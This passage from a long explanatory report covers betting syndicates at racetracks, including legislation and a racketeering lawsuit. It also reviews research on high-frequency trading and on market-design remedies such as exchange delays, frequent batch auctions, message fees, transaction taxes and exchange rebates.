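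The same definition would treat most customers' AI agents as retail bettors, however good their forecasts, because the agents would rarely need to place more than six bets a second. A speed limit can protect people from a syndicate that bets on thousands of combinations, but not from a slower program that is better at picking horses.

NYRA can benefit even if total betting stays flat, because retail bettors contribute more per dollar bet to tracks and purses than syndicates do. The Saratoga results are evidence against opponents' long-standing warning that tracks could not afford to lose syndicate money, but they cover only one season at an unusually popular track.

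### Equal terms, fixed odds and open data

A Kentucky bill, HB 39, would have gone further than NYRA's deadlines, which don't affect rebates. Its sponsor, state representative Matt Lehman, backed a long shot at Keeneland and won less than expected after syndicates bet heavily on the same horse, according to TrueNicks' *Kentucky Lawmaker Proposes Bill Targeting CAW*.

The Kentucky General Assembly's bill *An Act relating to pari-mutuel wagering* (2026) would have banned any advantage in pricing, rebates, access, information, technology or latency that was "not uniformly available to all patrons" making the same type of bet in the same pool. The bill went to a House committee on 14 January 2026 and died there, according to LegiScan's *KY HB39* (2026).

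Tracks could have complied with the bill by ending rebates. In the previous section's example, the syndicates would then have stopped betting before the underrated horse became a losing bet for its other backers. Tracks could also have complied by giving everyone the same rebate, which amounts to a lower takeout for all. The syndicates would still have had better forecasts. Tracks might have lost a lot of syndicate betting, but the bill failed, so nobody knows how much.

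Kentucky instead legalized fixed-odds betting, in which the bettor and the bookmaker agree on the payout when the bet is placed. The law, HB 904, passed its final House vote by 64 to 19 (TDN, *Kentucky Legislature Approves Anti-Stallion Cap, Fixed-Odds Bill*). The legislature overrode Governor Andy Beshear's veto on 14 April 2026 (HelloRookie, *Kentucky Fixed-Odds Horse Racing Is One Step Closer*, 2026). Michigan's gambling regulator has also added fixed-odds racing to the state's online sports betting (Dawson, *Michigan approves fixed-odds horse racing wagering*, 2026).

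Fixed odds fully protect the bettors who use them from late odds changes, but they expose the bookmaker to adverse selection from skilled bettors. The bookmaker can protect itself by offering everyone worse odds, which would cost casual bettors money, or by accepting only small bets from customers who win too often, which would mostly affect skilled retail bettors. Fixed odds could also draw retail money out of the pools, leaving syndicates with a larger share of the betting that remained.

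Another option is to help bettors predict the final odds. NYRA has been working on a public "data hub" with the raw betting data that syndicates' programs analyze. O'Rourke suggested in December 2025 that the data might be available as early as January, but NYRA still had no opening date at the end of that month. Daruty said online betting sites already give their customers access to such data.

Raw data is useful only to people with software to analyze it, although AI tools may make such software more common. A track could instead display its own forecast of the final odds, which everyone could use. But the forecast would change the bets. If bettors learned that a horse now at 6-1 would probably close at 3-1, some would back a different horse, and the forecast would turn out wrong. The track would have to allow for this reaction in its forecast.

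### The racketeering lawsuit

In October 2025, Ryan Dickey, a bettor who had wagered about $100 a week for 15 or 20 years, sued in federal court in New York. The defendants include Stronach, Churchill Downs, NYRA, Elite Turf Club and the two main tote companies. Six more bettors joined the suit in February 2026. They want to represent everyone in the United States who bet on Thoroughbred races in pools with syndicates but had no CAW account.

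The bettors are suing under RICO, a 1970 law originally aimed at the Mafia, which lets victims claim three times their losses. They must show a pattern of specific crimes, and their *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges two kinds. The first is mail and wire fraud. The bettors claim that the companies presented the pools as fair while giving a few customers rebates and faster connections. The second is running an illegal gambling business. State laws allow pari-mutuel betting on races, but the bettors argue that pools with such unequal terms no longer qualify.

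As evidence of harm, they cite Elite's own estimate that syndicates cost other bettors an extra 2.5% of their stakes at California's tracks. They also treat the deadlines at NYRA and Santa Anita as admissions that syndicates harm retail bettors. The second argument is weaker, since a company may restrict a lawful practice simply because its customers dislike it. If courts accepted it, other tracks would have a reason not to protect their customers.

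Dickey says he stopped betting on horses when he learned about the syndicates, and five of the other six say they have cut back. This is rare first-hand testimony that syndicates drive people away, but it comes from people seeking damages.

The companies defended themselves in letters to the court in December 2025, which TDN's *Two Sides Spar in CAW Lawsuit* quoted at length. Stronach's companies wrote that syndicates have the same data as other bettors and "simply crunch it differently", and compared rebates to the free hotel rooms that casinos give to big gamblers. Churchill Downs argued that every new bet changes the odds in a pool, so the displayed odds are not false just because they later change. NYRA denied taking part in any racketeering. Dickey replied that he objected to hidden advantages for a few customers, not to technology itself.

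The bettors accuse the companies of giving syndicates better information, but they partly concede the point by writing that the syndicates' ability to compare pools is "not a special data privilege". Their case that the companies treat customers unequally is stronger on rebates and connection speed, which the companies openly sell or grant to large customers. It is harder to determine whether offering those terms counts as fraud.

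In September 2026, the companies asked the judge to dismiss the case. Conneller reported that they argued the bettors could not show that the alleged scheme had caused them identifiable financial losses. This is a serious problem for the bettors, because someone whose horse finished fifth would have lost with or without the syndicates. In the earlier example, the late bets cost a person with a winning $10 ticket on the underrated horse $25.80, but they increased the payout for people who backed other horses. A regular bettor's total loss depends on which happened more often.

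Dickey's lawyers say the companies' detailed records would allow the losses to be calculated precisely. The records could show what each winning ticket would have paid without the syndicates' bets, assuming everyone else had bet the same way. But other people would have seen different odds, and no record can show how their bets might have changed.

No ruling on the motions had been reported by early December 2026. A dismissal would not settle whether syndicates harm retail bettors, because a judge could accept that they do and still find that the companies broke no law.

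## Does high-frequency trading improve prices, and who pays for it?

Researchers can study high-frequency trading (HFT) more closely than racing syndicates, because some stock exchanges have shared records showing which trades the fast firms made. These records suggest that the firms have probably made trading cheaper for people who buy a few shares at a time. Slower market makers and some large funds pay for these savings. Prices may also reflect less original research than they would without the fast firms.

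### Two ways to profit from speed

A market-making firm offers to buy and to sell at the same time, and earns the spread between the two prices. Suppose it offers to buy a share at $10.00 and to sell at $10.02. One investor sells it 100 shares, and a few seconds later another investor buys 100. The firm has made $2 and holds no shares. If the price had fallen to $9.95 before the second investor arrived, the firm would have been down about $5. Speed helps it withdraw its offer to buy at $10.00 when bad news breaks, before anyone can sell to it at that price.

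In latency arbitrage, a fast firm exploits market makers who are too slow to update their prices. The same share often trades on several exchanges. Suppose heavy buying on one exchange raises the highest price a buyer there will pay to $10.07, while a market maker on another exchange is still selling at $10.02. A fast firm buys 100 shares at $10.02, sells them at $10.07 and makes $5.

The market maker will try to cancel its outdated quote, but exchanges process messages one at a time, in the order they arrive, so somebody always comes first, even if everyone gets the news at the same instant. If five equally fast firms react and one of them is the maker, the maker will lose four times out of five. Many firms both add liquidity through market making and use it up through latency arbitrage.

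### More accurate prices, a few seconds sooner

*High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2013) studied 120 American stocks in 2008 and 2009, using records from Nasdaq that labeled the trades of 26 HFT firms and showed whether the firm was the maker or the taker in each trade. The firms accounted for about 42% of trading in the largest stocks and 18% in the smallest.

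To see whether these firms made prices more accurate, Brogaard and colleagues used a statistical model that splits each second's price into a part that reflects information, which changes permanently when news arrives, and a temporary error. For example, a fund's heavy selling might briefly push a share worth $50.00 down to $49.95. A firm that buys at $49.95 helps correct the error. If good news then makes the share worth $50.20, a firm that buys at $50.00 helps move the price to its new value.

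The HFT firms tended to buy when the permanent part of the price was rising and to trade against the temporary errors, including on the most volatile days. In the largest stocks, $10,000 of unexpected net buying by these firms was associated with a permanent price rise of 0.21 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or about a fifth of a cent on a $100 share.

This result came from the orders the firms used to accept other traders' offers. The firms' own posted offers tended to lose money to better-informed traders, and the firms relied on the spread and on payments from the exchange to offset those losses. However, the model includes only trades, so it leaves out price moves that market makers cause simply by changing their offers.

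The benefit to society is uncertain, because the firms predicted prices only three or four seconds ahead. Having an accurate share price three seconds sooner would not change a company's decision about whether to build a factory. Brogaard and colleagues acknowledge that if the information was about to become public anyway, the gain may be small or even negative once other traders' losses are included. A purchase like the one at $10.02 can count as improving the price, though the maker was already trying to raise its offer. The study also could not show how the same stocks would have traded without HFT.

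The evidence on spreads matters more to someone buying a few shares. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of this research, reports largely favorable early findings, with algorithmic trading narrowing spreads. But HFT firms did not take over most market making until the late 2000s, and most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come earlier, between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, according to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). The move from trading floors to computers therefore probably saved investors more than the later gains in speed did.

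A change in the fees for sending messages to an exchange is a better test of what HFT adds. The change led HFT firms to trade much less. Brogaard and colleagues cite research by Malinova, Park and Riordan that found spreads then widened and retail traders' costs rose. Retail investors were apparently better off when HFT firms traded more.

Since the flash crash of May 2010, critics have worried that fast makers will disappear when investors need them most. Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, studied a longer crisis, the market turmoil of early 2020. They trained a model on the 2009 Nasdaq records and used it to estimate how much fast firms traded as makers and as takers in 8,314 American stocks from 2010 to 2023. The estimated share of trading in which fast firms were the makers rose by about 13% during the crisis, so they did not disappear.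 Spreads still roughly tripled, which made trading more expensive.

### Counting races to outdated prices

Ordinary market data do not show races because they leave out the orders that arrived too late. Aquilina and colleagues used a fuller record that Britain's financial regulator obtained from the London Stock Exchange. It includes failed attempts to trade or cancel, and contains 2.2 billion messages about the shares of 350 large companies, sent over 43 trading days in 2015.

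They counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. At least one of them had to be trying to trade rather than cancel. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. This window depended on how quickly the exchange responded, and was never longer than half a millisecond.

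The average company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, only about four a day would have come that close together. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the losing message had reached the exchange first but fell behind because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. Races took up less than a twentieth of a second per day for the average company but accounted for about 22% of the trading in FTSE 100 shares.

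The average FTSE 100 race was worth only about £2. Total race profits equaled 0.53 basis points of all trading outside races, or 53 cents on a $10,000 trade. Investors paid an average spread of just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design without these races, such as one that processes orders in batches, would make trading about 17% cheaper. They think the cost is too small for ordinary households to worry about when planning their savings, but a fund that trades $10 billion a year would pay about $530,000.

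Extrapolating to stock markets worldwide, they estimate profits of about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending mainly on how long a race may last. This figure is less certain than the British one because it assumes that other markets work like London's did in 2015. Some of this money moves from one trader to another and isn't a loss to society. The waste is what firms spend on microwave links, undersea cables and even satellites to get ahead of one another.

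*Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) defends arbitrageurs on the grounds that somebody has to keep a share's prices in line when it trades on several exchanges, and it treats the race profits as the cost of doing so. This is a good reason not to ban arbitrage, but it does not show that the current cost is necessary. In London, takers won about 90% of the races, often against other takers who were only microseconds behind. The prices would have come into line almost as quickly without the fastest firm.

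Newer American data give some support to the idea that races discourage makers. Ibikunle and colleagues counted how often, between 2010 and 2023, the prices of 120 stocks jumped far enough to leave outdated offers behind. When these jumps were more frequent, fast firms did more taking and less making. A one-standard-deviation increase in jumps, roughly a typical departure from the average, was associated with changes of only 1% to 2%.

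### A few firms win most of the races

Six firms won 82% of the races in the London data. Four of the six specialized in taking offers, and in races they took about five times as much as they supplied. Traders outside the top six supplied 58% of the offers that others took in races, but took only about 20% themselves. Much of the money in races therefore goes from slower makers to a few fast takers. An AI agent that needs several seconds to decide would be one of the slower makers if it posted an offer and left it there.

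Trading firms benefit from being fast only if their rivals are slower. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2019), in *Risk and return in high-frequency trading*, studied HFT firms in Sweden and found that differences in relative speed accounted for large differences in trading performance. Firms performed better when they rose in the speed ranking by upgrading the computers they kept next to the exchange's. This suggests speed itself raises profits, although well-run firms may also be quicker to upgrade.

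Competition did not spread these profits more widely. An earlier version of *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* found that a few firms earned most of the revenue and that their share did not decline over five years. New firms were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. Unlike the racetrack rebates that only syndicates can get, a faster connection to an exchange is available to anyone who buys it, but it is worth little to a firm that is still slower than a rival.

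HFT firms' profits come from several groups of traders. *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012) used records that identified every trader in a popular futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. HFT firms made more than $23 million from this contract in August 2010. Most of that money came from traders the study classified as "opportunistic", and the rest came from institutions, retail traders and slower market makers.

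A retail trader who loses money to a fast firm may still be better off than without it, since a human dealer might have charged a wider spread. Brogaard and colleagues estimated that HFT firms earned about 43 cents for every $10,000 they traded, before paying for staff and technology. Whether this is a good deal for customers depends on what the firms' slower competitors would have charged.

### Small orders and large ones

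A person who wants 100 shares can usually buy them all at the best available price, so the spread is their main trading cost. A pension fund that wants 100,000 shares has to buy them in pieces, and other traders may notice.

Suppose that competition between fast market makers narrows the spread from four cents to two. Buyers then save a cent per share, because each pays half the spread. This saves the person $1 and the pension fund $1,000. But if fast traders detect the fund's order and buy ahead of it, they might raise the average price it pays by two cents per share. This costs the fund $2,000, so it ends up $1,000 worse off.

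In *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, van Kervel and Menkveld (2017) examined 5,136 large orders in Swedish stocks from 2011 to 2013. The orders came from two mutual funds, a sovereign wealth fund and a pension fund. The average order was worth $2.2 million and took 156 trades and a little over four hours to complete. The exchange published the names of the firms behind each trade, so van Kervel and Menkveld could follow ten large high-frequency trading firms while the orders were in progress.

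At first, the HFT firms helped institutions that were buying by selling to them, as market makers would. If an order was still going after about seven trading hours, the firms began buying too. After about 20 hours, they had bought around $300,000 more than they had sold. They did not build up such positions in similar periods when none of the four institutions was trading.

Prices usually stayed higher after the buy orders that the HFT firms had joined. This suggests that the institutions had good information about those companies and that the HFT firms had worked this out from the institutions' trades. If the institutions had merely needed to buy in a hurry, prices would have fallen back once they finished.

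The institution's costs were $4,480 higher when the HFT firms' trading alongside an order was one standard deviation heavier. That is a large difference, since the average order cost $4,294 in total. But the HFT firms' gross profit was only $850 higher, so they did not collect most of the extra cost. Some of it may have had nothing to do with them, because an order based on especially good information tends to push up the price and attract imitators, even if the imitators add nothing to the cost. Van Kervel and Menkveld do not claim that the HFT firms caused the difference. They also point out that human brokers used to see their clients' orders directly and could exploit them, so the problem may have been worse before HFT.

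Only about a sixth of the institutions' buy orders lasted long enough for the HFT firms to switch from selling to buying. Institutions may have benefited on the shorter orders, because the HFT firms were willing to sell to them. The conflict is therefore mainly between investors who place small or quick orders and those who place the largest, best-informed ones. Many people are on both sides, since they buy a few shares themselves and also have savings in a pension fund.

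### Does fast trading discourage research?

If fast traders profit from a fund's research, the fund may do less of it. Suppose a fund spends $50,000 to find out that a $10 share is really worth $11. If it can buy 100,000 shares at an average of $10.30, it makes $70,000, which more than covers the research. If algorithms detect its first purchases and push the average price up to $10.60, it makes only $40,000 and loses money overall.

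The algorithms have made the price reflect the fund's discovery sooner. But next time the fund may not bother with the research, and the share will stay at $10 until the company announces its results. Prices would then respond faster to known information but reflect less information from investors' own research.

Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, looked for this effect around American companies' earnings announcements. If a share rises by 10% over the month up to and including an announcement, with 4 points coming beforehand and 6 at the announcement, the announcement accounts for 60% of the rise. A high percentage suggests that few investors had worked out the news in advance. Across 54,879 quarterly observations of individual stocks, a one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading reduced the information in prices before the announcement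 by 9% to 13%.

Algorithms might simply prefer stocks that are hard to research. Weller addressed this possibility by using the one-cent steps in which American share prices generally move. A cent is 0.1% of a $10 share but only 0.01% of a $100 share, so offers for the more expensive share become outdated after a smaller percentage change in its value. This gives fast takers more opportunities. The price of one share depends little on the company's characteristics, because the company could have issued ten times as many shares at a tenth of the price. If expensive shares attract more algorithmic trading and their prices also contain less early information, the trading is a plausible cause.

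This argument fails if the share price affects research in some other way. For instance, low-priced shares might attract different investors, or the size of the one-cent step might change what it costs a fund to trade on its research. Ibikunle and colleagues used the same method and adjusted for company size, volatility, spreads and institutional trading. They acknowledge that nobody can directly test whether this removes the problem.

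Ibikunle and colleagues also revised Weller's conclusion by separating takers from makers. A one-standard-deviation increase in fast taking raised the announcement's share of the price change by 18%, while the same increase in fast making lowered it by 9%. Spreads were also 38% wider with more fast taking and 28% narrower with more fast making. Weller's measures of algorithmic trading mostly track fast taking, so they think his finding applies to takers, not to algorithms in general.

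The contrast between takers and makers is weaker evidence than it looks. Expensive shares have more fast taking, less fast making and less early information. The method attributes the lack of information entirely to the extra taking in one calculation and entirely to the reduced making in another, so it would have given opposite results for the two even if only one of them mattered. Ibikunle and colleagues also found opposite effects with a different method that considers both at once, so their conclusion may be right, but the percentages are not independent measurements.

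The long-run trend also partly fits the theory. The announcement's average share of the price change rose from about 42% in the early 2010s to about 60% in 2019, while fast taking increased. That share then fell sharply in 2020, when fast making grew. But other things changed over the same period, including how much money was in index funds, which do no research on individual companies.

An experiment by the SEC, the American securities regulator, supports Weller's finding more directly. In its Tick Size Pilot, the SEC raised the minimum price step from one cent to five for a randomly chosen group of smaller companies. Algorithmic trading in their shares fell. Price changes before earnings announcements became a better guide to the results, and more people visited the SEC's website to read the companies' filings. Because the choice was random, algorithmic traders' preference for certain stocks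 cannot explain these changes. But the larger step also changed spreads and the profits from market making, so the decline in algorithmic trading may not be the only reason investors did more research.

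## Do delays, fees and batch auctions protect slower traders?

Speed races on stock exchanges cost slower market makers money, and they pass part of that cost on to investors through wider spreads. Exchanges and governments have tried several ways to reduce it. Frequent auctions have the strongest theoretical case and some supporting evidence from Taiwan, but exchanges have little reason to adopt them. Short delays can help or harm, depending on which orders are exempt. Message fees and transaction taxes seem mostly to have made trading more expensive for ordinary investors.

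### Delays, and who gets to skip them

IEX, an American exchange, delays both incoming orders and the messages it sends back to traders by 350 microseconds, about a third of a millisecond. The delay comes from 61 kilometers of cable, according to WatersTechnology's *IEX Hits Back at NYSE, Nasdaq*.

This delay is much too short for a person or an AI agent to react to anything. It also doesn't help a maker whose offer is on display, because the maker's cancellation waits as long as the order trying to take the offer. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Value of a Millisecond* that firms would still race to be first in line. A random delay for everyone could be worse, since traders might send many copies of each order in the hope that one gets a short wait.

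The delay does protect hidden orders that follow the best price on other exchanges. Suppose a fund has a hidden order on IEX to buy at the highest price any buyer is showing nationwide, currently $10.00. Heavy selling elsewhere lowers that price to $9.98, and a fast firm rushes to sell to the fund at $10.00. IEX delays the firm's order but updates the fund's order immediately, so the fund is bidding only $9.98 when the firm's order arrives. Chen and colleagues cite a 2017 report that 80% of trading on IEX involved hidden orders.

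IEX became a full exchange in 2016 and moved shares to its new system in alphabetical order. *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) uses this order to measure the effect of the moves, since a company's name has little to do with how its shares trade. Trading costs and adverse selection fell, and costs fell most in shares that had traded heavily on IEX. The results on price efficiency were mixed.

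The delay may not explain all of this improvement, because IEX already used the delay when it was a private trading venue. Becoming an exchange also brought IEX's displayed offers under the trade-through rule, which stops American trading venues from ignoring a better price on another exchange. The rule covers only offers that traders can accept immediately, and the SEC decided that offers with a trivial delay still qualified, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves IEX's Registration as National Securities Exchange, Updates Automated Trading Interpretation*.

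TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, gave the exemption to traders instead. From September 2015, it delayed incoming orders by a random one to three milliseconds. Makers who paid a higher fee and offered a minimum amount, usually 500 or 700 shares, could post and cancel orders without the delay.

Suppose a pension fund wants 3,000 shares, and three exchanges, including Alpha, each have 1,000 for sale at $10.02. The fund's broker sends an order to all three at once. Two of the orders trade immediately. The makers on Alpha see those trades, guess that someone is buying a large amount, and cancel their offers before the third order gets through the delay. They then offer the shares again at $10.04, and the fund pays $20 more. If Alpha's delay were fixed, the broker could send that order slightly early so that all three arrived together, but the delay is random, so the broker can't know how early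 to send it.

Chen and colleagues found that makers used the exemption in this way. Before the change, traders who tried to buy or sell everything available at the best price got 85% of the shares displayed on Alpha. Afterward, they got only 34%.

Makers on other exchanges had no such warning. Alpha also began paying brokers a rebate for taking offers, which attracted small retail orders. The other exchanges were left with more of the large, well-informed orders and fewer of the harmless small ones, so their makers widened spreads to compensate. Makers on Alpha lost less to informed traders but didn't pass the savings on, because their warning came from trades elsewhere. If Alpha alone had shown the best price, large orders would have arrived there first, without warning.

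Chen and colleagues compared Alpha with CX-2, an exchange with nearly identical fees but no delay. Fast makers earned over a cent more per share on Alpha than on CX-2, while slower makers did worse on Alpha. These differences appeared only when offers exempt from the delay were present, which is good evidence that the exemption caused them.

It is less certain that trading costs rose across the whole market. Chen and colleagues estimate that the average spread across four exchanges widened by 0.24 cents, compared with an average of 3.47 cents beforehand. Nearly all the increase was in shares whose prices moved easily when someone traded. But *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), from the Bank of Canada, found no evidence that Alpha's redesign affected market-wide trading costs or drew many retail orders away from other exchanges. Both studies used comparisons over time, so other changes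 in late 2015 could have influenced the results.

IEX and Alpha differ most in how much choice an exempt trader has. IEX's computers move a hidden order to a public price by a fixed formula. Alpha's makers could look at what a customer was doing elsewhere and then decide whether to honor their offers.

### How a batch auction protects an outdated offer

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the races happen because exchanges process messages one at a time. A maker with an outdated offer usually loses a race against equally fast rivals (see the previous section). Its chance of losing is (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of firms in the race, including the maker.

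Faster technology does not improve these odds. If every firm halves its reaction time, the maker still has only one chance in N. Yet every firm has to keep spending on speed, because a firm that falls behind will lose every race. Investors pay for that spending through wider spreads, even when nobody has private information.

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and keeps them hidden until the interval ends. It then matches them at a single price. Arriving earlier within the interval brings no advantage. If too few shares are available for everyone who bid exactly the final price, the exchange divides them among those bidders in proportion to the size of their orders.

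Suppose a maker offers 100 shares at $10.02, and news raises their value to $10.10. In continuous trading, the first rival to arrive buys them at $10.02 and makes $8 at the maker's expense. In a batch auction, the maker usually has time to cancel before the interval ends. A rival who is 10 microseconds faster benefits only if the news comes so close to the end of the interval that the rival's order arrives in time but the maker's cancellation doesn't. With intervals of a tenth of a second, that happens about one time in 10,000.

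Even a maker who never cancels has some protection. If five firms would each buy 100 shares at any price below $10.10, they bid for 500 shares when only 100 are for sale. The price rises to about $10.10, so the maker loses nothing by selling. This is the more useful protection for people, and for AI agents that take several seconds to decide. But it depends on competition. If only one firm has understood the news, nobody bids against it, and it may get the shares for close to $10.02, even though the auction removes the advantage of reacting faster.

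A pari-mutuel betting pool pays everyone at the same odds, much as a batch auction gives everyone the same price. Late bets still hurt earlier bettors, because bettors cannot set a minimum payout. In a batch auction, a buyer can set a maximum price, such as $10.02. Someone else's late order may then stop the buyer from trading, but it cannot make them pay more than that maximum.

### Evidence from Taiwan and Europe

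The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran auctions every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. It was the only large stock market that still used auctions throughout the day, so its switch is the best available test of the theory.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares each of the 100 largest Taiwanese companies with a similar South Korean one to measure what happened when Taiwan replaced batch auctions with continuous trading. As the theory predicts, market makers' losses to adverse selection rose, by 36.4%. The part of the spread they kept after these losses fell by 10.9%, perhaps because they could now sell unwanted shares without waiting for the next auction. The increase in losses was larger in money terms, so investors' trading costs rose by 5.1%, or about 57 cents on a $10,000 trade. In shares that traded less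 often, the two effects canceled out.

Citadel Securities, one of the world's largest market makers, reached the opposite conclusion. Its *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) used Hong Kong as the comparison and estimated that the switch saved investors between 550 million and 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year.

| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison market | South Korea | Hong Kong |
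| Main periods | Three months before and three after, leaving out February to April 2020 | A full year before and after |
| Trading costs | Up 5.1% | Down |
| Shares on offer | Down 3.4% at the best price | More than doubled across the five best prices |
| Volume | Up | Up 15% |

The academic study is more convincing on costs. In its main estimate, Citadel Securities assumed that spreads had shrunk as much as two-minute price movements, rather than measuring spreads directly. Those movements can shrink for many other reasons. The year it studied after the switch also began in the worst weeks of the pandemic. Its volume figure is the 15-point gap between a 95% rise in Taiwan and an 80% rise in Hong Kong, but Taiwan's volume rose only about 8% relative to Hong Kong's.

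The two findings about shares on offer could both be right, because they cover different prices. If continuous trading led to slightly fewer shares at the best price but many more at the next-best prices, it would have made small orders more expensive and some large ones cheaper.

Latency arbitrage may not account for all of the extra adverse selection. Taiwan taxes share sales at 0.3%, or 0.15% for market makers. A fast trader has to make more than the tax on each share to profit from an outdated price, so market makers may have lost some of the money to traders with better information. The switch also left prices about as accurate as before. Indriawan and colleagues found that some measures of price efficiency improved, some worsened and others did not change.

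The length of the interval between auctions also matters. Taiwan shortened it from 25 seconds to five between 2010 and 2014, and Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that trading improved overall. Waiting longer for an auction evidently has drawbacks. An auction every tenth of a second might avoid most of them and still protect makers, but no large market has replaced continuous trading with auctions that short.

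Several European exchanges run short auctions alongside their continuous markets. These auctions grew after the European Union restricted "dark" trading, in which orders stay hidden until they trade. Research on their effects is inconclusive. Zhang and Ibikunle (2021), in *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints*, found that the auctions reduced adverse selection and made up for some of the liquidity lost to the restrictions. The published version of their research, *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions*, instead links the auctions to a significant decline in liquidity. Traders in Europe choose between the two kinds of market, so the results partly depend on who prefers auctions and do not show what would happen if everyone had to use them.

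### Why exchanges have not switched

Citadel Securities also raises practical objections. Traders in an auction cannot see a firm offer and accept it, and they don't know whether they have traded until the auction ends. When shares are scarce, dividing them in proportion to order size encourages traders to ask for more than they want. Market makers may also find it harder to keep prices consistent across exchanges. The uncertainty about whether an order has traded would matter much less with an interval of a tenth of a second than with Taiwan's five seconds, but the incentive to exaggerate orders would remain.

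Another obstacle to batch auctions is that exchanges earn money from continuous trading. They charge for each trade, and Indriawan and colleagues found that trading volume rose when Taiwan abandoned auctions. Exchanges also sell fast connections, which would be worth far less if speed stopped mattering.

*Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* shows why competition may not lead exchanges to adopt a better design. In its model, an exchange that did so would attract traders from its rivals, but the rivals would copy it, and all of them would then lose the income from selling speed. An established exchange is therefore better off not adopting the design first, even if investors would gain a great deal.

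This could explain why exchanges have mostly added auctions to existing markets. In 2021, for example, the SEC allowed the exchange operator Cboe to run them alongside continuous trading on BYX, one of its smaller exchanges. Jagannathan, an economist at Northwestern University, found that auctions a minute apart would make share price crashes much less severe. He called for carefully designed experiments to find out why auctions have not caught on, and whether academic researchers have missed something.

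### Message fees and transaction taxes

A regulator can also try to make fast trading more expensive. In April 2012, Canada's market regulator began charging firms according to how many messages they sent, including order changes and cancellations. Malinova, Park and Riordan found that retail traders' costs rose after the change.

Fast makers send far more messages than fast takers. A maker who offers the same share on several exchanges may have to revise every offer each time the price moves, and might send hundreds of messages for each trade. A latency arbitrageur can wait for an outdated offer and send a single order. A message fee therefore costs the maker much more than the arbitrageur, even though retail traders rely on makers' offers. Regulators could exempt makers, but would then need to define who counts as a maker.

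France and Italy taxed share purchases. From August 2012, France charged 0.2% on purchases of shares in French companies worth more than a billion euros. The tax applied to each trader's purchases minus sales at the end of the day, and market makers were exempt. A person who bought €10,000 of shares to keep paid €20, while a fast trader who bought and resold the same shares within the day paid nothing.

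The tax was therefore a poor way to make fast traders pay for the harm they cause. It also cost long-term buyers far more than the races do. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races in London cost 53 cents per $10,000, less than a thirtieth of the French tax on the same amount.

Supporters of financial transaction taxes hope to improve markets by driving out short-term speculators. Colliard and Hoffmann (2017), in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, found no support for this in France. Trading fell, which reduced liquidity and made the market work somewhat less well. Shares moved from short-term to long-term investors, as supporters wanted, but this did not make trading cheaper or prices more accurate.

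Italy introduced a similar tax in 2013, along with a separate charge aimed at high-frequency trading. The charge was 0.02% of the value of orders that a trader changed or canceled within half a second, once these exceeded a set proportion of the trader's orders. This targets speed more directly, but it has the same weakness as the Canadian fee. A firm can take somebody else's outdated offer without canceling any orders, so firms that win races as takers could largely avoid the charge. The makers they race against would have to pay it or rely on an exemption.

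### Rebates for posting offers

Most American exchanges charge takers a fee and use it to pay makers a rebate. The maximum fee is 30 cents per 100 shares for stocks priced at $1 or more, according to Katten's *SEC revises tick size access fees and round lot definition*. Suppose an exchange charges the full 30 cents and pays makers 25. When someone buys 100 shares at $10.02, the buyer's side pays $1,002.30, the maker receives $1,002.25 and the exchange keeps 5 cents. The rebate encourages makers to offer slightly better prices, but because of the fee, the displayed price understates the cost of trading.

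Brokers often pay the fees and keep the rebates themselves, and may charge the customer a flat commission or none at all. This creates a conflict of interest. Suppose a customer wants to sell 100 shares for at least $10.02. One exchange pays a 25-cent rebate but has a long line of sellers waiting at that price. Another pays nothing but would probably find a buyer sooner. The broker earns more by choosing the first exchange, but the customer may miss the sale if the price falls before the order reaches the front of the line.

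Some exchanges reverse the payments, charging makers and paying takers. Alpha did this when it introduced its delay. Canadian retail brokers often charge customers a flat fee and keep the rebate, so they had a reason to send small orders to Alpha first. Their customers did not necessarily get a worse price themselves.

Any trader can earn an exchange rebate by making an offer that someone else accepts, although exchanges often pay larger customers more. A racetrack's betting rebate rewards a syndicate only for betting a lot, and the syndicate doesn't offer a price to anyone. Both rebates can make an otherwise unprofitable trade worthwhile, but the exchange's is usually easier to justify because it rewards offers that other traders can use.

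In September 2024, the SEC decided to cut the maximum fee for takers from 30 cents per 100 shares to 10 cents. It also approved half-cent price steps for some shares, so makers could adjust their prices more finely. Exchanges and other opponents challenged the changes in court and lost in October 2025. The SEC then gave firms until November 2026 to comply.

MEMX (2026), an exchange operator, asked in February to keep the 30-cent fee cap for shares that still move in one-cent steps, and to charge up to 15 cents for shares switching to half-cent steps. In June, the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) postponed both the lower cap and the smaller price steps until November 2027, but took no position on MEMX's request. The SEC said firms already had too many other system changes to make in 2026. The 30-cent cap still applied in early December 2026.

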